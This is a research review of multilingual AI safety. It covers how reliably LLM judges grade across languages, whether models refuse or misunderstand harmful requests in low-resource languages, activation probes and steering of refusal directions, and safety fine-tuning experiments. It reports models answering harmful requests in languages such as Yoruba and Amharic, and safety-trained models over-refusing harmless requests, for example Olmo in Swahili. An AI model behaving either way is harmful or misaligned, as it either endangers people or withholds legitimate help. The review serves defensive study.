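To check GPT-5.2's grades, evaluators scored 300 of the answers and agreed with it on whether an answer was safe in 93.2% and 96.6% of cases. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Swahili and about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. Native speakers read the Bengali, Chinese and Thai answers, while the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages. The perfect Swahili score is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 grades Swahili accurately, because it is based on only 30 answers, which the evaluators read in machine translation.

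Model judges agree less often with native speakers of African languages. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three native speakers per language to label answers as refused, harmful or off-target. GPT-4.1 matched their majority label for 80% of the answers in Swahili, but only 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Using three categories instead of two leaves more room for disagreement, which may explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results. Newer judges did only slightly better. Across all six languages, agreement was 65.1% for GPT-4.1, 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% for Claude Opus 5.

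These errors may well have exaggerated the English reversal. Grok 4 shows the same reversal when GPT-4.1 is the judge, with harmful answers to 23.1% of requests in English and 9.0% in the African languages. But on a subset of 50 requests, native speakers judged 20.0% of its answers in the African languages to be harmful. The reversal could still be real, because the subset may have been harder than the full set and nobody relabelled the English answers.

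Many studies skip this check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight of them made no comparison with human or reference labels, and three of those eight were judging low-resource languages. Others validated the judge only in English, where it is likely to be most reliable. The review cites a study of 25 languages in which the judges' consistency averaged a κ of about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues found a κ of 0.75 when they compared three judges on 9,450 answers, perhaps because a refusal is easier to recognise than a good summary or translation.

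The choice of judge changed the results. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the unsafe-response rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%. The judges disagreed on 17.7% of answers to the 100 requests with the largest τ values, compared with 9.8% for the other requests. Across all requests, disagreement correlated only weakly with the size of τ (about 0.10), so grading errors probably explain some of the extreme gaps but few of the ordinary ones.

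Chance matters most when researchers collect only one answer to each request. Zhang and colleagues simulated models that differed only in one underlying level of safety. That difference explained 24% of the variance in the results with one answer per request and 73% with ten. In the real data, τ values estimated from separate batches of answers correlated at about 0.89, so they are not mostly noise. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request in one run and answering it in the next, so a single run is least reliable in the languages these tests are meant to examine. The XSafety check used one run, which makes it weaker confirmation of the English reversal.

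### Refusing, or failing to understand

Grok might look safer in Bengali only because it understands Bengali less well than English. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for answers in which Grok said that it couldn't read the language, asked for a translation or clearly missed the topic. It found such failures in 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined, and in about 4% of those in Javanese. With these answers removed, Grok's unsafe-response rate was 22.3% in English and 16.1% in Javanese, which had the highest rate of the three other languages. On this evidence, misunderstanding doesn't explain why Grok gave fewer unsafe answers in these languages than in English, although the small language model that classified the answers could also misread Javanese.

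*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* gives a very different picture. For this study, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues had native speakers judge a sample of 2,160 answers separately for harm and understanding. More than half of the 400 requests were new ones about Nigerian politics, ethnic groups and everyday life, and the rest were adapted from existing tests.

| Model | Refused: English | Refused: Yoruba | Harmful: English | Harmful: Yoruba | Understood: English | Understood: Yoruba |
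|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 68% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 50% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 74% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 82% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 99% | 8% |

Qwen3 has the lowest harm rate in Yoruba, but it refused almost nothing and understood only 8% of the requests. Some of Llama 3.1's Yoruba answers only repeated the question, and some of Aya 101's were a single greeting repeated. Gemini's low harm rate is better evidence of safety because it understood 92% of the requests and refused over half.

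The measure of understanding is also flawed. GPT-4o Mini scored higher for understanding in Yoruba than in English, which is implausible. The raters may have marked some of its short English refusals as showing no understanding. That can't explain the very low scores of Qwen3 and the Llama models in Yoruba, because they refused almost nothing in that language. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, Qwen3 understood 87% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 28%, compared with 13% in English. This is much better evidence that safety behaviour failed to transfer than any of Qwen3's Yoruba figures.

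The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different models. Zhang and colleagues tested Grok, a large commercial model, for incomprehension in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Anyanwu and colleagues didn't test any version of Grok, and four of their six models were open, with uneven coverage of African languages. The 2.2% figure can't be assumed to hold for a small open model in Yoruba, and the Yoruba results are no reason to dismiss a low harm rate for Grok in Bengali.

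Akinode and colleagues tested 16 models in English and seven African languages. Their averages leave out isiXhosa, for which some Grok results are missing. The average refusal rate for harmful requests was 78.1% in English and 62.7% in the African languages, a gap of 15.4 percentage points. Harmful answers rose by only 1.4 points, from 15.8% to 17.2%. Off-target answers accounted for most of the gap, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%. Treating the fall in refusals as a rise in harmful answers would therefore overstate that rise about tenfold. Some models had much larger increases than the average. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 13.9% harmful answers to 32.6%.

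### What a test has to report

Believable evidence of a gap therefore starts with three rates for each language: refusals, harmful answers, and answers that are neither. Under the grading instructions for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, an answer earns no credit for safety if it is harmless only because it is incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language. Measuring the same rates for harmless requests helps to identify the cause of a gap. Akinode and colleagues found that DeepSeek 3.2 gave off-target answers to 11% of harmless requests in English and 47% in Amharic, so its trouble with Amharic isn't confined to dangerous subjects.

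If languages are compared using only the requests that a model understood, they may be tested on different sets of requests, because understanding depends on the language. The requests understood in Yoruba, for example, may be the simpler ones. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* treats this comparison only as a secondary check. In a pilot with two languages, including only the understood requests cut one estimated effect on unsafe answers from 7.2 to 3.8 percentage points.

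Readers also need to know who checked the translations, in which languages, and whether the gap remains after removing items that failed the check. If a language model graded the answers, its agreement with people who read the language should be reported for each language, because an average over ten languages can hide a judge that is reliable in Swahili and poor in Amharic. The review of LLM judges also recommends describing the people used for comparison, including their command of the language and knowledge of the subject. Researchers should collect several answers to each request and report the gap with a margin of error and the rates for both languages.

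## Measurements inside models: is the harm recognised but not refused?

When a chatbot answers a harmful request in Amharic, the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have processed the request much as it would a harmless one, or its internal activity may have marked the request as harmful, as it would in English, without a refusal following. The first problem probably requires more training in Amharic, while the second might need only a small adjustment. Researchers tell the two apart using open models, whose activations anyone can read.

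In this work, "recognise" means only that a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that a simple calculation can detect.

### From activations to a harmfulness score

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. After each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers usually take the list for the last token of the request or of the short template that follows it, because by then the model has processed the whole request. They turn it into a score in three steps:

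1. They average the lists for many harmful requests, and separately for many harmless ones.
2. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and divide the result by its length. This gives the *harmfulness direction*.
3. For a new request, they multiply each number in its list by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. This sum, called a projection, is the request's harmfulness score.

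In symbols, with μ for an average and h(x) for the list that belongs to request x:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|, and score(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the English averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). An average harmful request then scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and an average harmless one scores 0.2. Suppose also that the model refuses any request that scores above the midpoint, 2.7. If the Amharic averages are (2, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, their scores are 2.2 and 0. The model therefore answers the average harmful request in Amharic, even though that request scores well above the average harmless one. A threshold of 1.1, the midpoint of the Amharic scores, would separate the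 two.

Researchers often measure separation by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Lowering every Amharic score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged, so a model that refuses only above a fixed score could have a perfect AUC in Amharic and still refuse nothing.

### The claim of a shared direction

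Much of this work tests a claim from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which examined 14 languages. The paper calculates its "refusal direction" by the same subtraction, then picks the layer where the direction most affects refusals. Directions from different languages were roughly parallel. Strengthening or weakening a direction taken from one language changed refusals in the others too, if the model already refused reliably in the source language. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma 2's compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but Yoruba was an outlier, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

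If the direction is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less in some languages. The paper attributes this to weak separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. It measures separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama 3.1 the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yoruba scored higher than German, yet Llama refused far less in Yoruba. In German it complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests. The paper suggests that Yoruba's score is misleadingly high because its harmful requests form a compact cluster. If so, the score is a poor test of whether weak separation explains the lower refusal rates.

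### Evidence that the harm is still readable

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested the weak-separation explanation on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It extended the 14-language dataset to 23 languages, again with Google Translate, and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl into ten high-resource languages (more than 1% each), seven medium-resource languages (0.1–1%) and six low-resource languages (less than 0.1%). Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests.

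On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. The last average covers very different results:

| Language | Qwen: harmful refused | Qwen: harmless refused | Gemma: harmful refused | Gemma: harmless refused | Llama: harmful refused | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
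| Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 86.2% | 1.0% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 72.7% | 14.4% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 8.4% | 54.9% | 3.8% | 40.2% | 8.0% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 7.0% | 74.3% | 5.4% | 44.8% | 5.2% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 11.6% | 67.0% | 5.8% | 40.9% | 4.8% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 66.6% | 30.4% | 20.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen refused harmful requests ten times as often in Yoruba as in Amharic, but it refused harmless requests in Yoruba almost as often as harmful ones. Its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests therefore barely differed in either language.

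Aziz and colleagues then computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other 13. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the weakest low-resource ones. It was often high in languages where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, much as in the two-number example. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though the low-resource languages needed a larger addition than the high-resource ones.

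This is good evidence that these models have some information about harm in low-resource languages, but weaker evidence that they recognise harm as such. The harmful requests came from safety tests such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the two groups also differ in subject. A score that responds to words about weapons or hacking would separate them well, even if the model couldn't tell a request to break into a house from one about preventing burglary. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and length. It found that harm could be detected inside three models except in some of the lowest-resource languages, including Yoruba, where detection fell close to chance in the later layers. The same model may therefore recognise harm without refusing in some languages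 and fail to recognise it in others.

### Repairing refusals with 64 examples

If the scores have only shifted, resetting the threshold should help. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one, and recalibrated it for each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds the harmfulness direction to the activations when the classifier labels a request as harmful, which makes a refusal more likely, and suppresses that signal when the label is harmless, to limit over-refusal.

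They judged the repair by its *selectivity*, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero.

| Model | No repair | Repair with high-resource data only | Repair with 32 examples per class added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

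With the added examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, an average gap of 54.5 points. The best competing method reached 33.6 points with the same data. Llama's results are the most informative, because a threshold borrowed from other languages made it perform worse, while a few examples in the target language then made it perform better than it had originally. This would be expected if the signal is present in each language but at a different level.

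A third of harmful requests still got no refusal, for reasons that varied by model. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 93.7% of these requests as harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 67.8% of them as harmful, but the model didn't refuse them even with the direction added. Of the harmful Amharic requests put to Qwen, the classifier flagged 83.6%, but 52.1% were flagged and still not refused.

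Some of those Amharic failures may not be harmful answers. GPT-4o mini, which graded the answers, was told to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal unless the text clearly declined. It also tends to over-report refusals. In an audit of 600 answers, people agreed with its grades on 92.5%, and in 32 of the 45 disagreements it had labelled an answer a refusal when they had not.

Aziz and colleagues report that the repair preserved the models' general ability, which they measured with a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the six languages. Scores barely changed, but they were only about 23% to 35% before the repair, and guessing among four options would give 25%. With scores this low, the test had little ability to detect a loss. The low scores also raise doubts about how much the models understood in these languages before the repair.

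The method also did well on requests that weren't plain translations. On IndoSafety, a test that includes locally written requests in Indonesian and related languages, it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. In a subset about regional sensitivities, the classifier missed only 2–3% of the requests, but 39.4% of them in Qwen and 49.8% in Llama were flagged and still not refused.

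### Languages where the signal looks weak

Ivanova found less encouraging results in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. She tested one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests and how well its activations separated them from harmless ones.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
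| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here, refusal is mostly weaker in languages where separation is weaker, as the weak-separation explanation predicts. Adding the English direction cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik requests had little reliable effect on refusals in any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that languages share the direction to varying degrees, and that it works best in those where the model already refuses fairly well.

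Ivanova took her measurements at layer 30, which worked best for English. Bashkir's direction matched the English one most closely around layers 35–40, and Tajik's around layers 20–25, so separation may be better at other layers than the low scores at layer 30 suggest. Translation may also have weakened the signal. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native speakers of the three target languages, and was least confident about Bashkir.

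Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct translated requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and write a localised version of each. They asked how much of the English signal remains when a request is in one of these languages:

retained signal = (d_English · d_other) / (d_English · d_English) × 100%

Here d is the harmful average minus the harmless average in each language, before dividing by length. In the two-number example, d is (4, 3) in English and (2, 1) in Amharic, so the retained signal is 11/25, or 44%. A low figure can mean that the difference is smaller, points in a different direction, or both. A negative figure means that harmful requests score below harmless ones on average.

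At the 16th layer of a Mistral, a Llama and a Qwen2.5 model, the retained signal was below 10% for 11 of the 12 pairs of language and model, and negative for several. Swahili in Llama retained 27.3% for literal translations and 27.7% for localised requests. Cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores size, was also close to zero in most cases, so the low figures aren't only due to a smaller difference.

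The localised requests gave nearly the same direction as the literal translations, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. Both calculations subtract the same harmless average, which would make the directions somewhat similar anyway. Still, these results don't suggest that local wording is the main reason for the lost signal, because the translated requests had already lost most of it.

Oppong and colleagues also describe a case in which Mistral seems to have understood a harmful request, answering in fluent Swahili and helping with it. In Amharic, however, the models often repeated the request or produced corrupted script. Their tokenisers split Amharic words into many small fragments, which could distort the activations before any safety behaviour comes into play. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational because they compared activations without changing them.

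### Safety features tied to a language

A direction is a coarse summary of what a model computes. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into a small number of active components called features. They looked for features that predicted whether the model's answer would be harmful and features that identified the language of the request, then measured how similar their directions were. They used the same three models as Aziz and colleagues and tested English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi, so the study doesn't cover the least-resourced languages.

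The features for harm and for language were clearly entangled in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, where the safety signals were strongest, but mostly separate in Gemma. English shared the least with other languages in the late layers of all three models, which complicates any method that relies on English as the source of safety behaviour.

Entanglement matters because reducing harmful answers can also change the language a model writes in. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar suppressed the features linked to harmful answers in Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also shifted away from Hindi, while Gemma largely stayed in it. In another experiment, they replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones and also suppressed the Vietnamese features linked to safe answers. Harmful answers fell by 2–6 percentage points. In Qwen, where the features of the two languages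 were very similar, the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 points. A user could get a safer answer in a language they can't read. Choosing safety features unrelated to language kept the output in Vietnamese but reduced harm less.

In the study by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma had the weakest entanglement and the best refusals in low-resource languages. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence.

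### How far the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. If researchers calculate a silhouette score from whole activations, as the papers' descriptions suggest, every number in them counts, including the thousands unrelated to harm. Suppose two groups vary randomly in 100 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages differ by 4 in just one of them. The silhouette score would be about 0.04, close to Ivanova's figure for Bashkir, while the AUC along that one number would be above 0.99. The same groups can therefore be poorly separated by Ivanova's measure and well separated by that of Aziz and colleagues. To find out whether this happens in Bashkir and Tajik, someone would have to calculate both measures on the same activations.

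The results for Amharic are harder to reconcile. For Llama, Oppong and colleagues report a retained signal of about −7%, so harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored higher in a Llama model of similar size, with an AUC well above chance. A shift in the threshold can't explain why the order reversed. The studies used different requests and layers, and one derived its direction from English alone while the other pooled ten languages. Any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

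The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper is stronger than their evidence. In their more careful conclusion, they claim only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. Their results support this for Swahili, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, where local calibration improved selectivity in all three models. The case that models recognise harm but simply fail to act on it is weaker in Amharic, where Qwen often didn't refuse even with the direction added, and in Bashkir and Tajik, where the English direction only partly restored refusals. Models may need further training in languages like these.

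All these measurements come from open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may understand Amharic or Tajik much better, which could remove the failure to recognise harm and leave only the failure to refuse. Only the developers can check this in the main commercial chatbots, because outsiders can't read the activations.

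## Training experiments: does safety training in one language carry to others?

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in English but answers them in Slovak. It was trained on far less Slovak text than English, it probably had less safety training in Slovak, and the Slovak test requests may be poor translations. Comparing its answers or activations in the two languages can't separate these causes. A training experiment can isolate the effect of safety training, because researchers control it directly. They train copies of the same model on safety data in different languages or mixes of languages, keeping the method, the harms and the number of examples the same. If a copy trained on only English safety data still gives harmful answers in Slovak, and a copy trained on Slovak safety data doesn't, the language of the safety data made the difference. Translation and grading errors affect both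 copies in much the same way, so they are unlikely to explain it.

### English alone against twelve languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues used RefusEU for an experiment of this kind. They took two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had altered to stop them refusing, and trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Here, DPO makes each preferred refusal more likely relative to the rejected harmful answer. They used 2,889 requests per language for training and another 1,400 per language for testing.

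The table gives unsafe-response rates averaged over six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six that the study calls low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). Two guard models graded the answers, and GPT-4o mini settled their disagreements.

| Training data | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource |
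|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed, no new training | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Training on English data alone produced most of the reduction in harmful answers in both models. The remaining gaps were mainly in the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages lowered those rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. The paper says that the twelve-language mix gave the lowest rates in both models, but its own figures show this only for the 70B model. In the 8B model, that mix had the highest average rate of the four. The 70B model's improvement may also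 be due to the amount of training data, because the twelve-language mix contained twelve times as many examples as the English one.

The researchers also trained copies of the 8B model on one language each, with equal numbers of examples. Training in English produced the lowest average unsafe-response rate across the twelve test languages, at 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for French, 8.1% for Polish and 20.8% for Latvian. In seven of the other eleven languages, English training did better than training in the language itself. The rate in Latvian, for instance, was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, where the model gave harmful answers to 35.0% of requests.

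Having the same number of examples in each language doesn't make the data equally good. In an audit of 100 examples per language, the reviewer judged the rejected answer to be dangerous in 93 of the English examples but only 63 of the Latvian ones, so the Latvian data gave the model a weaker contrast to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, since French also had 63 and transferred well. Each language had only one training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

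### Answers in the wrong language

Despite its good results, the small model answered in the user's language much less often after English-only training. The share of requests answered in the same language fell from 73.8% to 23.4% in Slovak, from 82.1% to 40.8% in Czech, and from 88.1% to 44.6% in German. After the same training, the 70B model answered in the user's language at least 99% of the time.

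Switching to English may be why the smaller model looked safer in Slovak than the larger one. If it refuses in English, it avoids a harmful answer without having learned to refuse in Slovak, and the user may not be able to read the refusal. Nobody has tested this explanation. English training data can't be the only cause of the switching, because a copy trained only on German answered German requests in German just 17.0% of the time.

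The models' general knowledge hardly changed. Average scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test, fell by at most 0.3 points in any of the four mixes. The models' writing declined more, which the Global MMLU scores did not reflect. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 short tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and had another model score the results from 1 to 5. Training on all twelve languages lowered the average correctness score in the low-resource languages from 2.05 to 1.71 in the 8B model and from 4.15 to 3.31 in the 70B model.

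The experiment didn't measure over-refusal. A model that refused everything would have an unsafe-response rate of zero, and training in which every preferred answer is a refusal could well push a model towards this. A later test of a public RefusEU-trained Llama found an unsafe-response rate of 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which are in RefusEU. This could mean that the safety training transferred very well to those languages, or that the model refuses nearly everything.

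The starting models may also have made transfer look easier than it is. Meta had already given them safety training, and removing their refusals may have left parts of that training intact. The new English examples could then have restored the earlier safety behaviour in several languages at once. English safety training might transfer less in a model that had no safety training before.

### Two earlier results that seem to disagree

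Two studies in 2024 reached apparently opposite conclusions about transfer. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues translated a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Kamba, and used it to train Llama 2 7B, which had no prior safety training. Fine-tuning on all the languages together cut the rate of harmful answers from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource group, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource group. Reinforcement learning from human feedback cut the rates to 66.0% and 78.0% respectively. When they fine-tuned on a single language, high-resource data helped only high-resource languages, and low-resource data helped neither group.

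Shen and colleagues blame the small amount of low-resource text in the model's initial training. If they are right, adding safety examples in Igbo won't achieve much until the model knows Igbo better. But they machine-translated the training examples, so poor translations could have had the same effect. Their harmful rate also excludes irrelevant answers, so in low-resource languages it covers only about a quarter of the model's answers.

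Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found much stronger transfer. They trained several models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English continuations, then prompted the models with the beginnings of toxic texts in 17 languages and collected 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

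Before English training, 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons, the individual units of the network, promoted toxic words in many languages. Directly suppressing those 36 neurons cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English training had reduced the activity of the same neurons, which explains how it could affect toxicity in Korean or Russian.

Both results can hold because the tasks are different. A model can become less toxic by making certain words less likely, whatever the text is about, but to refuse a request it has to work out what the user wants and say no coherently. The languages differ too. Li and colleagues could test only high- and mid-resource languages, because their toxicity scorer didn't support others. Even among these, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. Languages improved more when mGPT represented their sentences much like the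 English translations (a correlation of 0.73).

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found a similar pattern for refusals. Languages that shared more of a model's internal safety pathways with high-resource languages were safer to begin with. Transfer therefore seems to depend on how much a model uses the same internal pathways for both languages. English training examples may be nearly enough for Spanish but do little for Igbo in the same model.

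### Templates in 44 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model*, by Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag at ETH Zurich, extends safety training to many more languages. The researchers started with 2,500 harmful English requests. A language model replaced the words that made each request harmful with labelled slots, translated the template, and filled the slots in the target language to produce harmful and harmless versions with nearly the same wording. For example, a question about hiding an object from someone is harmless if the object is a birthday present. For some harmful requests, the model also chose local groups, institutions or events from a list compiled for each language. Other models checked the results.

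The researchers kept 500 of the original requests for testing and used the rest to train models in 44 languages. They first fine-tuned each model on refusals of the harmful requests, helpful answers to the harmless ones, and a large amount of ordinary instruction data. They then used DPO, mostly with pairs that taught the model to prefer a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal.

The table gives results on a separate set made from 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages. "Harmful answered" is the unsafe-response rate. "Harmless refused" is the share of harmless look-alikes that a model declined, counting only those it could safely answer in full.

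| Model | Harmful answered: before | Harmful answered: fine-tuned | Harmful answered: after DPO | Harmless refused: before | Harmless refused: fine-tuned | Harmless refused: after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

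Both Apertus models ended up better on both measures. Llama became much safer with slightly more over-refusal, while Olmo paid heavily for its improvement.

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were not used in the safety training. The unsafe-response rate in these sixteen fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in Apertus 8B, from 15.1% to 3.3% in Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% in Llama. The final rates in the 44 languages used for training were only slightly lower, at 1.1%, 2.8% and 2.0%. This is good evidence that refusals carry over to new languages, but many of the sixteen are closely related to training languages. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, for instance, and Urdu to Hindi. Only two of the sixteen, Hausa and Zulu, are sub-Saharan African languages, and Apertus's unsafe-response rate fell much less in them, from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu.

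Including a language in the training data didn't guarantee safer responses in that language either. Olmo's unsafe-response rate in Amharic, one of the 44 training languages, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The training may have made Olmo better at answering in Amharic without teaching it to refuse, but the rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

The experiment compares models before and after training but does not include a model trained only on the English part of the data. It therefore shows that the training as a whole works, but not how much of the improvement required data in 44 languages. The RefusEU results are a reason not to assume that all of it did.

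### The price of more refusals

Olmo's over-refusal rate stayed at about 10% in English, but its average across the other languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. In Swahili, Olmo's unsafe-response rate fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Apertus 8B went from refusing no harmless requests in Yoruba to refusing 27.3%. Some single-language rates are rough because they rest on fewer than 30 graded answers, but a Swahili speaker could clearly find the safer Olmo much less useful.

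The averages may exaggerate over-refusal. When safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes may have been reasonable. A second judge classed most of the extra over-refusal after fine-tuning as partial or hedged answers rather than outright refusals. Two other judges also found a fall in harmful answers, although they often disagreed with the main judge about individual answers.

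General ability fell as well. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, dropped from 63.3% to 51.4% in Apertus 8B and from 84.0% to 68.5% in Llama. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, Apertus 8B lost nothing but Llama fell from 72.0% to 63.6%. The researchers suggest that the instruction data they mixed in may have caused part of the loss, in which case better data could reduce it. Both tests are in English, so they can't show whether the models lost more in other languages. Aziz and colleagues avoid retraining by resetting a model's threshold for refusal, but the model still fails to refuse many harmful requests.

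### What translated training data leave out

These experiments mostly test whether a model can apply an existing idea of harm in another language. In the ETH Zurich data, every request originated in English, and its translated and localised versions keep the English original's harm label. The local names change only who or what the request is about. Localised harmful requests made up only 1.8% of the fine-tuning mix. After training, Apertus 8B gave unsafe responses to 0.1% of localised prompts, but those prompts also came from English templates, so the result is weak evidence about harms that no English template describes.

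Other recent methods also rely on translation. *Who Bridges Safety?* translates harmful requests and their correct answers from a high-resource language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes all its multilingual training requests from XSafety, which is a set of translations. Better proofreading would improve the wording of such data but would not add harms that the original list missed. Krasnodębska and colleagues mention an exception, a 2024 collection of human-annotated requests in eight languages that distinguishes global harms from local ones.

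Controlled comparisons of English-only and multilingual safety training are also scarce outside Europe. RefusEU covers only European languages written in the Latin alphabet and one family of models. Shen and colleagues included Hausa, Igbo and Kamba, but used a 2023 model that could barely follow instructions in those languages. The template experiments cover far more languages, but the researchers trained only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested larger ones without further training. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading commercial model. It is therefore unknown whether a large current model would need safety examples in languages such as Igbo or Amharic, more ordinary text in them, or both. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Tibetan dataset from 2026 that covers every stage from initial training to safety training, which is the kind of resource needed to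 test this.

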